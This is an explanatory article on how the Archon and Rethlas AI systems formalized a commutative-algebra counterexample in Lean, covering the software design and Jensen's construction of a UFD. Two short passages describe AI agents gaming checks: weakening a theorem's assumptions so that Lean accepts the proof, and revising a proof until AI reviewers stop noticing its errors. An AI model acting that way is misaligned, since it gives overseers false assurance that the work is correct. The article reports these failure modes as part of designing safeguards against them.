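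The one sentence of help concerned a step in Problem 4 about where the roots of a polynomial lie. Archon first tried to use Rouché's theorem, a result from complex analysis used to count the roots inside a closed curve. Mathlib does not have this theorem, and Archon made no progress for a long time. The supervisor then wrote, "Use Vieta's formulas." These formulas relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. For example, if x² + bx + c has roots r and s, then r + s = −b and rs = c. With this hint, Archon turned the step into an algebraic calculation and finished it within an hour.

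In another step of the same problem, Archon found an algebraic route by itself. OpenAI's proof applied the residue theorem to a quotient of two polynomials. The theorem turns an integral around a closed curve into a sum of numbers called residues, one for each point inside the curve where the denominator is zero. A standard Lean proof would require a theory of such integrals and a definition of the inside of a curve, which Mathlib did not have. But Archon needed only the sum of the residues, which the Euler–Jacobi formula expresses directly in terms of the denominator's roots.

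A small example shows why no integrals are needed. The function x³/((x − a)(x − b)), with a and b different, has residue a³/(a − b) at a and b³/(b − a) at b. Their sum is (a³ − b³)/(a − b), which equals a² + ab + b². Lean can check this last equality by multiplying out.

The team later returned to Problem 6, which asks how large a sparse set of vertices every graph must contain. OpenAI's proof gave a lower bound with the constant ε/256, where ε measures how sparse the set has to be. The mathematician Ingo Althöfer found two proofs with better constants, ε/20 and 3ε/40. For frenzymath's *Archon-FirstProof-problem6-augmentation*, the team had Archon formalize both for about $50 in total. Much of the saving over the original $750 probably came from extending the existing formalization.

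### Later versions of the software

Version 0.1.0 of the public release ran planning, proving and reviewing in a fixed order. The team reported stronger results with the setup Archon had developed from, in which OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, was in charge of Claude Code. OpenClaw could choose the next step based on the state of the project, recover from crashed sessions, and send an agent that tried to give up straight back to work with new hints.

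Version 0.2.0, available by early June 2026, adds more supervision to Archon itself. The Plan Agent now maintains a blueprint, an informal outline of the proof, and writes each part of it before the corresponding Lean code. A new refactoring agent can restructure the project at the Plan Agent's request. Archon also saves the results of every phase, so a user can return to an earlier state if a run goes wrong.

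Users can also switch on several reviewing agents, which are off by default. The team added them to address common failures from its early experiments, and each examines the work from a fresh context. A strategy critic can question a plan before other agents spend hours on it, which might have helped with the failed first approach to constructing A. A progress critic assesses whether the work is moving forward. For planning, the team also recommends an agent that reviews the blueprint. For the review phase, it recommends one agent that audits the Lean code and another that compares the code with the blueprint, which can reveal a lemma that Lean accepts but that differs from the blueprint's version.

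Archon can now run different models on the same file in parallel, chosen from Claude, Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek. When one model finishes the file, the others get ten more minutes, and a separate agent then selects the best proof of each theorem. According to the documentation, the team has tested Archon only with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet, so it is unclear how much the other models contribute.

Users can also list theorem statements that no agent may change. Otherwise, an agent that cannot prove a theorem could add an assumption that makes it easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof of the weaker theorem.

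## What passed between Rethlas and Archon

Rethlas gave Archon a single Markdown file containing the finished informal proof. When Archon's Lean Agent got stuck, it could request an informal argument from another AI model or, for a larger obstacle, from Rethlas. But the team's preprint and software documentation don't describe Archon calling Rethlas during the Anderson project, or Rethlas changing its proof because something had failed in Lean.

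### The proof file

Each lemma in the file, like the main theorem, has a label, a statement and a proof, with formulas in LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics. The statements of cited theorems stand inside the proofs that use them, along with details of the source paper. In outline, the lemma that provides the ring A looks like this, with summaries in parentheses:

```markdown
# lemma lem:jensen_special_case

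## statement
(a suitable UFD A with completion T exists)

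## proof
Complete cited statement:
(Jensen's Corollary 2.4 in full, with identifiers)
(why T and P = (0) satisfy its conditions)
```

This layout suits a formalization because the file keeps statements separate from proofs, and the Lean Agent needs exact statements first to set up the project. The full citations also help, because a phrase such as "by Jensen's theorem" would leave Archon to work out which version Rethlas used and which hypotheses to check.

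The statement of the main theorem is the entire problem text that Rethlas received, so it includes the definitions of quasi-complete and weakly quasi-complete rings. The file leaves some other terms undefined, such as "analytically irreducible", which means that a ring's completion is a domain. The Lean project has its own definition of that term.

Many of Rethlas's labels have recognizable counterparts in the Lean code:

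| In Rethlas's file | In the Lean project |
|---|---|
| `lem:complete_domain_choice` | `T_isDomain`, `T_isAdicComplete`, `T_ringKrullDim`, `Q_height_one`, `Q_not_isPrincipal` and others |
| `lem:jensen_special_case` | `jensen_special_case` |
| `lem:a_is_weak_and_has_bad_quotient` | `a_isWeaklyQuasiComplete`, `exists_prime_bad_quotient` |
| `thm:main` | `main_theorem` |
| Quotient criterion (cited) | `isQuasiComplete_iff_quotients_wqc` |
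| Completion criterion (cited) | `isWeaklyQuasiComplete_iff_primes_meet` |
| One-dimensional criterion (cited) | `dim1_wqc_iff_analyticallyIrreducible` |

The lemma about T became many Lean theorems because it combines several claims in one phrase. Rethlas calls T a complete two-dimensional Cohen–Macaulay local domain. The Lean project proves separately that T is a domain, local, Noetherian and complete, and that it has dimension two and depth at least two.

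`jensen_special_case` is the only name Archon kept exactly as it was in Rethlas's proof. This suggests that Archon worked from Rethlas's original file, because the tidier version in the team's preprint numbers its lemmas instead of naming them. Rethlas cited a source for this result, and Archon replaced that citation with nearly the whole `Jensen` folder.

The file contains only the finished argument. It leaves out Plans A and C, which Rethlas tried and gave up, and the results of Rethlas's literature searches.

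Rethlas and Archon are separate programs, and a text file is enough to connect them. In the public release of Archon, the user puts the informal proof into the project's folder with the other sources. The team does not say whether a person or a program copied the file for the Anderson project. Archon can also work without Rethlas, as it did in the FirstProof trials, where the informal proofs came from OpenAI.

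### How Rethlas checks a proof

Rethlas checked the proof before Archon received it. *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, a set of lecture notes, explains the procedure based on Rethlas's public code: one Codex agent generates proofs and another verifies them.

The generation agent reads the problem and any references the user has supplied, then searches for further literature. As it works, it writes its intermediate conclusions, examples, counterexamples and failed attempts to memory files, which it can search later. When it has a complete proof, it saves it as `blueprint.md` and sends the statement and the proof to the verification agent. (This "blueprint" is the proof itself, unlike the outline that Archon's Plan Agent writes in version 0.2.0.)

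The verification agent receives the statement, the proof and a fixed set of instructions, but not the notes from the search. It checks the proof in order for invalid steps, missing assumptions and unjustified jumps. When the proof cites a theorem, the agent is instructed to search for the original text and then compare its definitions and hypotheses with those in the proof.

It reports critical errors, such as a false statement or a circular argument, and gaps, where a nontrivial justification is missing. The verdict is "correct" only if there are no critical errors and no gaps. Otherwise, the verdict is "wrong" and comes with hints for repairing the proof. The generation agent then revises the proof and resubmits all of it. Once a version passes, the agent saves it as `blueprint_verified.md`.

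This loop does not use Lean. A language model judges whether a missing step counts as a gap, so a proof can pass with no reported gaps and still omit details that Lean requires. For example, the verification agent accepted the Anderson proof even though the proof's argument that x and y are linearly independent modulo M² is incomplete.

The verification agent missed a more serious problem in another of the team's tests, which concerned algebraic groups (groups defined by polynomial equations). Rethlas needed a fact from a copyrighted book that it could not access, so it cited a theorem in a survey article instead. The survey's proof of that theorem refers to the book, but the survey's statement of the theorem does not include the fact. The verification agent still accepted Rethlas's proof, although its instructions tell it to compare cited theorems with the way a proof uses them. Human experts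 found the problem and supplied the right reference. In a Lean project, the proof would have remained incomplete until someone proved the missing fact.

Repeated revision can also hide errors. *Natural-Language Proof Systems* describes this problem in AI Co-Mathematician, another system in which AI reviewers send work back for revision. A draft may change until the reviewers no longer notice the errors that remain. Rethlas could fail in the same way, because it stops as soon as the verification agent finds nothing wrong.

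Archon's Lean Agent and Plan Agent also revise their work in a cycle, but Lean itself checks whether each proof is complete. This cycle does not depend on Rethlas's verification agent, which had finished its work on the Anderson proof before Archon began.

### Asking for help

Archon gets outside mathematical help through a tool called "Ask Informal Agent". When the informal proof does not explain a step in enough detail, or takes a route that is hard to formalize, the Lean Agent can use the tool to request an ordinary written proof of the step or a different strategy.

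Archon usually sends the question to Gemini, Google's AI model, as a short request. For a larger obstacle, Archon may start Rethlas, which can search the literature and work on the question for much longer. Rethlas took 44 minutes on the algebraic group problem, about as long as on Anderson's question.

Archon stores the suggestions apart from the original papers, and the Lean Agent still has to turn each one into code that Lean accepts. A wrong answer from Gemini or Rethlas can therefore waste time, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

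The tool lets Archon request new arguments, but it doesn't correct the original file. If the Lean Agent found that one of Rethlas's lemmas was false, it could ask for another way to reach the conclusion, and Rethlas might find one. But the team describes no mechanism for sending Lean's error messages into Rethlas's repair loop and returning a corrected version of the whole proof.

The public release of Archon includes a simpler version of the tool, which makes one call to an external model and gets back a proof sketch. According to frenzymath, the team's internal version is "more involved" and not yet ready for release. Users can connect the public tool to OpenAI, Gemini or OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. Archon also works without the tool.

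The developers have seen no "obvious performance drop" with the single call, probably, they think, because Claude Code checks and improves the sketches itself. frenzymath makes the same statement in the documentation for version 0.1.0, also without measurements. The single call may reduce performance little in most cases, since the internal version usually makes only a short call to Gemini anyway. A difference would be most likely on hard obstacles, where the internal version can start Rethlas, but the developers do not report separate results for these.

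### The evidence from the Anderson project

The team's preprint describes an informal agent that generates plausible proofs and a formal agent that formalizes them and fills in missing details. This division of work requires only the initial file to pass between them. The preprint's briefer description of the two systems as working "in tandem" could suggest a continuing exchange.

Archon probably asked an informal agent for help during the Anderson project. The team writes that Archon does this when it meets mathematical difficulties and then records the possible routes. They add that this and Archon's other design choices were central to the Anderson formalization, but they give no example of a question Archon asked or an answer it received. Their account of the computing cost mentions only Claude subscriptions, which is weak evidence against such requests because a few short ones to Gemini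 would have cost very little.

There is less reason to think that Archon called Rethlas. The team reports that Archon filled gaps in the informal proof without additional informal context, which rules out help from Gemini or Rethlas with those steps. It also says that Archon diagnosed on its own why its first approach to constructing A failed. The mistake was in Archon's own version of Jensen's construction. Rethlas had only cited that construction, so it had nothing to correct in its file. When the team later tested whether outside advice would speed up one difficult part of the project, the advice came from a person.

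The published proof shows no sign of revision either. The file that the team reproduces still contains the incomplete argument about x and y, which Archon must have completed or replaced to prove `Q_not_isPrincipal`. frenzymath's *Rethlas Results*, the team's index of Rethlas's raw outputs, lists Problem 8a (Anderson's question) but no version revised after the formalization.

The source of one idea is unclear. To prove that a ring in Jensen's construction is a UFD, Archon used Kaplansky's criterion, a test for unique factorization that does not appear explicitly in any of its reference papers. The team says Archon found this route independently, but the informal agent is one of Archon's tools, so the suggestion could have come from Claude, Gemini or Rethlas. Archon's session logs might show the source, but the preprint does not include them.

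## Filling gaps in the library and in the written proof

Most of Archon's Lean code covers mathematics that Rethlas did not write out. Rethlas cited theorems that Mathlib does not contain, asserted some steps in a phrase, and relied on general theories that Mathlib only partly covered, such as the theory of Cohen–Macaulay rings.

### A map of the code

The project has only about 4,400 lines outside the `Jensen` folder. The main files, as Ju and colleagues describe them, are these:

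```text
Basic.lean                  the two properties
QuasiCompleteRing/
  QuasiCompleteRing.lean    Anderson's three criteria
  Complete.lean             Chevalley's theorem
CompleteDomain/
  Domain.lean               the ring T; T is a domain
  LocalRing.lean            T is local, Noetherian, complete
  CompleteDomain.lean       the dimension of T; the ideal Q
Jensen/
  Defs.lean                 trivial generic formal fibers
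  NSubring.lean             definition of N-subrings
  Adjoin/                   adding elements to an N-subring
  CloseUp/                  control of finitely generated ideals
  KrullDomain/              unique factorization
  TransfiniteUnion.lean     unions of chains of N-subrings
  Construction/             the construction as a whole
  Application.lean          its application to T
  Jensen.lean               existence of the ring A
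Main.lean                   the quotient A/aA; the final theorem
```

N-subrings are the small local UFDs inside T from which Archon builds A.

Rethlas needs only a few short paragraphs to get from the ideal Q to a quotient of A that is not weakly quasi-complete. Archon divides this passage into separate theorems in `Main.lean`, and it proves two facts about T that Jensen's theorem requires in `Jensen.lean`:

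| Step in the informal proof | Lean theorem |
|---|---|
| T and T/M have the same cardinality | `jensen_T_card_eq_residue_card` |
| T has depth at least two | `jensen_T_depth_ge_two` |
| Q is not the zero ideal | `Q_ne_bot` |
| q = Q ∩ A has height one | `contraction_height_one` |
| A prime element a generates q | `ufd_height_one_principal` |
| A/aA has dimension one | `quotient_prime_dim_one` |
| The completion of A/aA is not a domain | `quotient_not_analytically_irreducible` |

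### Theorems cited from papers

Ju and colleagues do not describe how Archon proved Anderson's three criteria, including the one Rethlas cited from Farley, but each criterion has a fairly short proof.

On paper, the quotient criterion takes one line, because a chain in R with intersection I becomes a chain in R/I with intersection zero. A Lean proof has to justify moving the intersection into the quotient, which fails for some chains. For example, the chain in C[X,Y] localized at (X,Y) that uses the Taylor polynomials of eˣ − 1 has intersection zero, but setting Y to zero turns each of its ideals into the ideal generated by X, so the intersection is no longer zero. This cannot happen in the quotient criterion, because every ideal in the chain contains I. Archon's theorem covers only quotients by ideals other than R itself, because R/R is the zero ring, which has no maximal ideal and so is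 not local.

Chevalley's theorem, that complete rings are quasi-complete, involves a limit. Archon followed the proof in Anderson's chapter. One can see why the theorem holds by correcting an element step by step until it lies in every ideal of the chain.

Let A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … be a chain of ideals in a complete ring R, with intersection I. For each r, every decreasing chain of ideals in R/mʳ eventually stops shrinking, so by skipping some of the Aₙ we can assume that Aᵣ + mʳ = Aₙ + mʳ for all n ≥ r. Now fix k and take any b in Aₖ. Since b also lies in Aₖ₊₁ + mᵏ, some b′ in Aₖ₊₁ differs from b by an element of mᵏ. Likewise, some b″ in Aₖ₊₂ differs from b′ by an element of mᵏ⁺¹, and so on. These elements converge to a limit c because R is complete. Ideals of a Noetherian local ring contain the limits of their convergent sequences, so c lies in every Aₙ and hence in I. Since b − c lies in mᵏ, it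 follows that b lies in I + mᵏ, as quasi-completeness requires.

The same construction gives the harder half of the completion criterion. As in GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, a chain that violates weak quasi-completeness in a domain R leads to a nonzero limit c in the completion, and no nonzero multiple of c lies in R. The proof then needs a nonzero prime ideal of the completion that contains no nonzero element of R. Among the ideals that contain c but no nonzero element of R, let P be one that no other such ideal contains. If s and t lie outside P, then the ideal generated by P and s is larger than P, so it must contain a nonzero element of R. The same is true of the ideal generated by P and t. The product of these two elements is nonzero because R is a domain, and it lies in the ideal generated by P and st. Hence st cannot lie in P, and P is prime.

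The other half uses the chain of ideals Iₙ described earlier, where each Iₙ consists of the elements of R close to such a prime ideal P. An element in every Iₙ is a limit of elements of P, so it lies in P and must be zero. But each Iₙ contains elements of R arbitrarily close to a fixed nonzero element of P, so the chain never shrinks into high powers of m.

The one-dimensional criterion follows from the completion criterion. Let R be a one-dimensional Noetherian local domain. If its completion is a domain, the completion's only nonzero prime ideal is the maximal ideal, which contains m, so R is weakly quasi-complete. If the completion is not a domain, its zero ideal is not prime, so it has a nonzero minimal prime ideal P. Every element of a minimal prime ideal is a zero divisor, but no nonzero element of R is a zero divisor in the completion. So P contains no nonzero element of R, and R is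 not weakly quasi-complete.

Archon proved all three criteria as equivalences, although the counterexample uses only one direction of each. Archon's one-dimensional criterion covers only the weak property, while Anderson's version covers both.

Archon formalized Chevalley's theorem even though the main proof does not need it. Ju and colleagues do not explain why, but Archon may simply have formalized everything in the problem statement. The project takes results from six papers, and the counterexample depends on five of them.

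### Steps asserted without proof

Rethlas concluded that T is a domain because the substitution x = uv, y = u², z = v² identifies it with the ring of power series in u², uv and v². The substitution clearly produces every such series, but the argument also requires that it send no nonzero element of T to zero, which Rethlas did not prove.

A short proof uses even and odd exponents. In T, we can replace every x² by yz, so each element has the form f(y,z) + x·g(y,z), where f and g are power series in two variables. The substitution turns this into

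f(u²,v²) + uv·g(u²,v²).

Both u and v have even exponents in every term of the first part and odd exponents in every term of the second, so no term of one part can cancel a term of the other. If the sum is zero, both parts are zero, and therefore so are f and g.

Archon worked with the coefficients instead. It showed that any series F in x, y and z that the substitution sends to zero is a multiple of x² − yz, by constructing the quotient G explicitly and checking the product term by term. According to Ju and colleagues, it consulted no external reference for this. They do not give the formula, but only one series G can work. If F(i,j,k) is the coefficient of xⁱyʲzᵏ in F, then the corresponding coefficient of G has to be

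G(i,j,k) = F(i+2, j, k) + F(i+4, j−1, k−1) + F(i+6, j−2, k−2) + …

where the sum ends before an exponent of y or z becomes negative. For F = x⁴ − y²z², for example, the formula gives G = x² + yz.

When we multiply G by x² − yz, the coefficients of F with i ≥ 2 come out correctly for any F. For i = 0 and i = 1, they do so only if

F(i, j, k) + F(i+2, j−1, k−1) + F(i+4, j−2, k−2) + … = 0.

The left-hand side is the coefficient of uⁱ⁺²ʲvⁱ⁺²ᵏ after the substitution, so it is zero by assumption. These sums are also the coefficients of f (for i = 0) and g (for i = 1) in the shorter proof, so the two arguments are closely related. The coefficient version makes explicit what it means to replace x² by yz infinitely many times in a power series.

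Another gap concerns the cardinality of T, which must equal that of C for Jensen's theorem to apply. Rethlas writes that a power series ring in finitely many variables over "the uncountable field" C has the same cardinality as C. This is true, but it does not follow from C being uncountable.

A power series in three variables has one coefficient for each of countably many monomials. Over a field with κ elements, there are therefore κ^ℵ₀ power series, where ℵ₀ is the cardinality of the natural numbers. The complex numbers have the cardinality of the continuum, 𝔠 = 2^ℵ₀, for which

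𝔠^ℵ₀ = (2^ℵ₀)^ℵ₀ = 2^(ℵ₀·ℵ₀) = 2^ℵ₀ = 𝔠.

T has the cardinality of the continuum, 𝔠. It has at least 𝔠 elements because it contains C, and at most 𝔠 because it is a quotient of the power series ring, which has 𝔠^ℵ₀ = 𝔠 elements. Archon identified that the argument depends on this equality and applied the Mathlib lemma for it.

The equality can fail for other uncountable fields. Let ℵ₁, ℵ₂, … be the infinite cardinals that follow ℵ₀, let ℵ_ω be the smallest cardinal larger than all of them, and let k be the field of rational functions over the rational numbers in ℵ_ω variables. This field has ℵ_ω elements. Suppose a list of length ℵ_ω contained every infinite sequence of elements of k. For each n, the first ℵₙ sequences on the list have at most ℵₙ different nth terms, so we can choose an element of k that is not among them as the nth term of a new sequence. The new sequence differs from each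 of the first ℵₙ sequences for every n, so it is not on the list. Hence there are more power series over k than elements of k, and Jensen's theorem would not apply if we replaced C by k in the definition of T.

Ju and colleagues call the missing arguments "non-trivial" when they discuss Archon, but "minor details that a human mathematician would consider negligible" when they discuss Rethlas. The second description fits these two examples better, since each has a proof of a few lines. The examples show that Archon can supply a missing argument and find the correct reason for a true claim. They are weak evidence that it can handle a serious gap, and Jensen's construction is a much harder test of that.

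### Theory that Mathlib lacked

Rethlas derives the Cohen–Macaulay property of T from general theory. The power series ring Cx,y,z is a regular local ring, meaning that its maximal ideal can be generated by as many elements as the ring's dimension, here three. Regular local rings are Cohen–Macaulay, and so are their quotients by a nonzero element of the maximal ideal, such as x² − yz.

Much of this theory already existed in Lean, but outside Mathlib. *Formalization of Auslander–Buchsbaum–Serre criterion in Lean4* (2025) includes a proof that dividing a local ring by an element that is not a zero divisor does not change whether the ring is Cohen–Macaulay. It also includes a proof that localizations of Cohen–Macaulay local rings are Cohen–Macaulay, a result Rethlas used to check Jensen's third condition.

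Such work can take a long time to reach Mathlib, where other contributors review each addition. In *Cohen Macaulay rings*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Guan (2025) announced a project on these rings in April 2025. By late September nearly all of its proofs were complete, but many were not yet in the library. Thmoas-Guan (2025) proposed the definition of a regular local ring in August, in *feat(RingTheory): definition of regular local ring*, and it entered Mathlib seven months later, on 30 March 2026. That was five days before the Peking University team posted its preprint, probably too late for the Anderson project to use the definition.

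Depth was difficult to define in general. The Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, uses the definition given earlier, based on the length of a sequence of elements. Guan's group chose a definition based on Ext, a construction from homological algebra, because it also covers the depth of one module with respect to another. The two definitions agree for finitely generated modules over Noetherian rings. But Mathlib's version of Ext works only for two modules in the same universe, one of the levels into which Lean sorts its types. Joël Riou, who had written much of the relevant code, thought that removing this restriction would be "extremely painful".

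Archon had only one ring to consider, so it did not need the general theory, only a proof that T has dimension two and depth at least two. Ju and colleagues do not describe its proofs of these facts, but elementary ones exist. As before, the sequence y, z shows that the depth is at least two. The chain of prime ideals (0) ⊂ Q ⊂ M shows that the dimension is at least two. By Krull's height theorem, which was in Mathlib by May 2025, a prime ideal that is minimal among those containing n given elements has height at most n. Every prime ideal of T that contains y and z also contains x, because x² = yz, and so it must be M. Hence M has height at most two, which gives the upper bound on the dimension.

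These two facts also settle Jensen's third condition, which concerns prime ideals J of height greater than one for which the localization of T at J has depth one. In a ring of dimension two, only the maximal ideal M has height greater than one. Localizing T at M does not change T, and T has depth at least two. So no such J exists, and the proof does not need the general theorem about localizations.

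The low dimension also allows a shorter proof that q = Q ∩ A has height at most one, which Rethlas proves using the faithful flatness of T over A. Since A has dimension two, if q had height two, it would be the maximal ideal of A. That ideal generates M in T, so Q would contain M, which is false.

The project also needed very little of the theory of formal fibers, because the main proof uses only the property that Archon called `HasTrivialGenericFormalFiber`. This property is the condition in the completion criterion, so Archon could deduce the weak quasi-completeness of A directly from Jensen's construction.

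Archon proved unique factorization using Kaplansky's criterion, which avoided the need for the theory of Krull domains missing from Mathlib. The criterion was already in Mathlib by January 2026, according to a reply to Mayer (2026) in *Regular local ring is a UFD project*.

Mathlib's commutative algebra had grown quickly before the Anderson project. Epstein (2023) asked on the chat forum how much of the subject was available and was told that Mathlib had no dimension theory. An undated version of Mathlib's documentation page *Regular sequences and weakly regular sequences* still lists depth among the topics to be added. Mathlib had a file on depth by 14 April 2026, ten days after the preprint appeared, when Thmoas-Guan (2026), in *chore(RingTheory/Depth): move depth to separate folder*, proposed giving the subject its own folder "for the coming contents". As more of this theory enters Mathlib,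 a new formalization could take more facts about T from the library, but it would still have to build A.

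## Formalizing Jensen's construction of the ring

Rethlas obtained the ring A by citing Jensen's corollary. Archon had to build A from three papers totaling 46 pages (nine by Heitmann, 23 by Loepp and 14 by Jensen). All three papers construct a ring by starting with a small subring of T and adding elements of T until the ring meets every requirement. Building A takes uncountably many additions, all of which must preserve unique factorization.

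### The requirements on A

Heitmann's work contains a test for whether a subring of a complete local ring has that ring as its completion, which *Are complete intersections complete intersections?* (2011) quotes. Let A be a subring of T whose only maximal ideal is M ∩ A, where M is the maximal ideal of T. Then A is Noetherian with completion T exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Every element of T differs from some element of A by an element of M².
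2. IT ∩ A = I for every finitely generated ideal I of A, where IT is the ideal that I generates in T.

Condition 2 makes A Noetherian. For any ideal J of A, finitely many elements of J generate JT because T is Noetherian. By condition 2, these elements generate the ideal JT ∩ A in A. That ideal contains J, so they generate J. Condition 1 lets us approximate an element of T by elements of A to within M², then M³, and so on. Condition 2, applied to the powers of the maximal ideal of A, ensures that an element of A lies in Mⁿ exactly when it lies in the nth power of that maximal ideal.

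A must also be a UFD, and every nonzero prime ideal of T must contain a nonzero element of A. Apart from unique factorization, each requirement asks for new elements:

- For each u in T, A needs an element of the coset u + M², the set of elements that differ from u by something in M².
- For each nonzero prime ideal of T, A needs a nonzero element of that ideal.
- If an element c of A lies in IT, A needs enough elements to write c as a combination of the generators of I.

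### N-subrings

An N-subring is a ring that can serve as an intermediate stage. Jensen takes the definition from Heitmann. It requires a UFD R inside T whose only maximal ideal is M ∩ R, though R need not be Noetherian. R must also satisfy three conditions:

1. R has fewer elements than T/M. (If T/M is countable, R may be countable too.)
2. No nonzero element of R lies in an associated prime of T.
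3. If t is not a zero divisor in T and P is an associated prime of T/tT, then P ∩ R has height at most one.

These conditions become simpler for the cone ring T, whose elements are power series in x, y and z with x² = yz. The quotient T/M is the field of complex numbers, so R must have fewer than 𝔠 elements, where 𝔠 is the cardinality of the continuum. The second condition holds because T is a domain. The prime ideals P in the third condition are the height-one prime ideals of T.

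The third condition excludes rings R from which the construction cannot reach A. For example, let F be the field of rational numbers, and let R consist of the fractions of polynomials in x and y over F whose denominators have a nonzero constant term. R is a UFD, but the ideal Q = (x,y) of T has height one while Q ∩ R has height two. If x and y remained prime in A, then Q ∩ A would contain two non-associate primes and would also have height two, which is impossible when T is the completion of A.

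The construction starts with the integer multiples of 1, together with the inverses of those outside M. *Noncatenary splinters in prime characteristic* (2024) starts the same way and uses the same method for another class of rings. In the cone ring every nonzero integer has an inverse, so the first N-subring is F.

### Adding one element

Suppose that J is a nonzero prime ideal of T and that an N-subring R contains no nonzero element of J. We choose an element t of J, form the ring R[t] of polynomials in t with coefficients in R, and invert the elements outside M. The result must again be an N-subring.

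This works if t is not a root of any nonzero polynomial over R, and if this remains true modulo every height-one prime P of T that contains a nonzero element of R. Then R[t] behaves like a polynomial ring, so it is a UFD and every prime element of R remains prime in R[t].

We also have to check the third condition for a height-one prime P of T. If P contains a nonzero element of R, then a polynomial in t lies in P only when all its coefficients do, so P ∩ R[t] has the same height as P ∩ R. Otherwise, P ∩ R[t] contains no nonzero constant polynomial, and such a prime ideal of a polynomial ring in one variable has height at most one.

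It remains to find t. Under the rule, t cannot lie in certain cosets r + P, where P is either (0) or one of the height-one primes of T that already meet R. There are fewer than 𝔠 of these cosets, because each nonzero element of R lies in only finitely many height-one primes of T, and there are at most max(ℵ₀, κ) polynomial equations over a ring with κ elements.

None of these primes contains J. Suppose that g and h generate J (more generators require only a longer expression). For each P, at most one complex number λ puts g + λh in P, since two such numbers would put both h and g in P. We can therefore choose λ so that a = g + λh lies outside every P. Each forbidden coset contains at most one multiple μa with μ complex, because the difference of two would be a nonzero complex multiple of a in P, which would put a itself in P. There are 𝔠 complex numbers and fewer than 𝔠 forbidden cosets,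 so some μa lies in none of them, and we take it as t.

The same argument lets us add an element u + t of a given coset u + M², for a suitable t in M². *Controlling the Dimensions of Formal Fibers of a Unique Factorization Domain* (2016) uses a step of this form to build UFDs with other properties.

For the cone, we could start from F and add y, so that the ring contains a nonzero element of Q. Next we want an element of x + M². We can add x + z², because modulo Q it becomes z², which satisfies no polynomial equation over the rational numbers. We cannot add x itself, because it lies in Q and the ring already contains a nonzero element of Q.

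With this start, the prime element a that generates Q ∩ A can be y, since y is prime in the second ring and stays prime at every later stage. The completion of A/yA is T/yT, the ring of power series in x and z with x² = 0, which is not a domain. The method allows such choices of starting ring. *Characterization of Completions of Noncatenary Local Domains and Noncatenary Local UFDs* (2017), for example, replaces Heitmann's starting ring with a larger N-subring that already contains generators of a chosen ideal.

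### Closing up an ideal

The remaining task concerns an ideal I of R and an element c of R that lies in IT. If I has a single generator y₁, then c already lies in I. In this case c = ty₁ for some t in T, and we can cancel any common factors of c and y₁ in R. If y₁ were not invertible after this, some height-one prime of T would contain both y₁ and c, and its intersection with R would have height at least two. The third condition rules this out, so y₁ is invertible and t lies in R.

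Ideals with two generators y₁ and y₂ are harder. (These letters follow the papers and are unrelated to the variables x, y and z.) We can again assume that the generators have no common factor. Since c lies in IT, we have

c = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

for some x₁ and x₂ in T, but these coefficients need not lie in R. Adding them to R may destroy unique factorization. Suppose that y₂ = gk and c = gh, where y₁, g, h and k are independent variables over F. Then

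x₁y₁ = g(h − kx₂),

which gives one element of R[x₁, x₂] two different factorizations. The element x₁/g would reconcile them, but it is not in R[x₁, x₂].

Heitmann and Loepp therefore use a larger ring, the intersection

B = R[x₁, 1/y₂] ∩ R[x₂, 1/y₁],

and then invert the elements of B outside M. Both x₁ and x₂ belong to B, since the equation for c lets us express each in terms of the other. In the example, x₁/g also belongs to B. It lies in the first ring because g divides y₂, and in the second because it equals (h − kx₂)/y₁.

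B lies inside T, even though the two larger rings contain inverses that T lacks. Each element of B can be written both as u/y₂ⁿ and as v/y₁ᵐ, with u and v in T, so uy₁ᵐ = vy₂ⁿ. By the third condition, no height-one prime of T contains both y₁ and y₂, so y₂ⁿ divides u in T.

We also need x₁ and x₂ to satisfy no unwanted polynomial equations. For any t in T, the equation for c still holds if we replace x₁ by x₁ + ty₂ and x₂ by x₂ − ty₁. A counting argument like the previous one gives a suitable t. Jensen says that Loepp handles ideals with more generators by induction on the number of generators.

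This closes up I for one element c. A ring with κ elements has at most max(ℵ₀, κ) pairs consisting of a finitely generated ideal and an element, so we can work through all of them without making the ring much larger. The enlarged ring has new ideals, so we repeat the process infinitely many times and take the union. Every pair in the union appears after finitely many rounds, and the next round handles it.

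### Ordinals and uncountably many stages

The construction has 𝔠 tasks. There are 𝔠 cosets of M², one for each choice of a constant term and coefficients of x, y and z, and at most 𝔠 prime ideals of T, since each is finitely generated. Numbering the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on would provide only countably many stages.

Ordinals extend this numbering. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and the first ordinal after all of those is ω + ω. Every ordinal except 0 is either a successor, which directly follows another ordinal, or a limit, such as ω, which has no ordinal directly before it. Every nonempty set of ordinals has a smallest member, so no infinite sequence of ordinals is strictly decreasing.

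Transfinite recursion defines an object for each ordinal in terms of the objects for all smaller ordinals. Here it defines a ring R_α for each ordinal α in three cases:

- R₀ is the starting ring F.
- At a successor α + 1, R_α grows to complete the next task and close up its ideals.
- At a limit α, R_α is the union of all earlier rings.

We use the axiom of choice to list the 𝔠 tasks along the ordinals, making the list as short as possible so that each task has fewer than 𝔠 tasks before it. This keeps every R_α smaller than 𝔠, as the counting argument requires.

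A union of UFDs need not be a UFD. For example, the polynomials in X, in the square root of X, in its fourth root, and so on each form a UFD, but in their union X can be factored indefinitely and has no factorization into primes. Jensen's construction avoids this because primes in each ring remain prime in all later rings. Every element of the union lies in some R_α, so its prime factorization there remains valid in the union. The third condition also holds in the union. If a height-one prime of T met the union in an ideal of height two, that ideal would contain two non-associate primes, and both would lie in some R_α, contradicting the condition there. *Completions of Extremely Noncatenary Noetherian UFDs* (2025) uses a lemma to show that the union at each intermediate stage is again an N-subring.

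A is the union of all the R_α. It has 𝔠 elements, so it is too large to be an N-subring, but nothing more needs to be added. It is still a UFD and meets all the requirements.

According to Ju and colleagues, the published accounts describe the construction of the rings as a recursion with unions at limits, but omit much of the bookkeeping that a Lean proof needs.

### Archon's first attempt

Archon first tried to avoid the recursion by using Zorn's lemma, which often replaces a transfinite construction in algebra. By this lemma, a partially ordered collection has a maximal member if every chain in it has an upper bound in the collection. The natural plan would be to take a maximal N-subring and argue that it satisfies all the requirements, since otherwise one could enlarge it.

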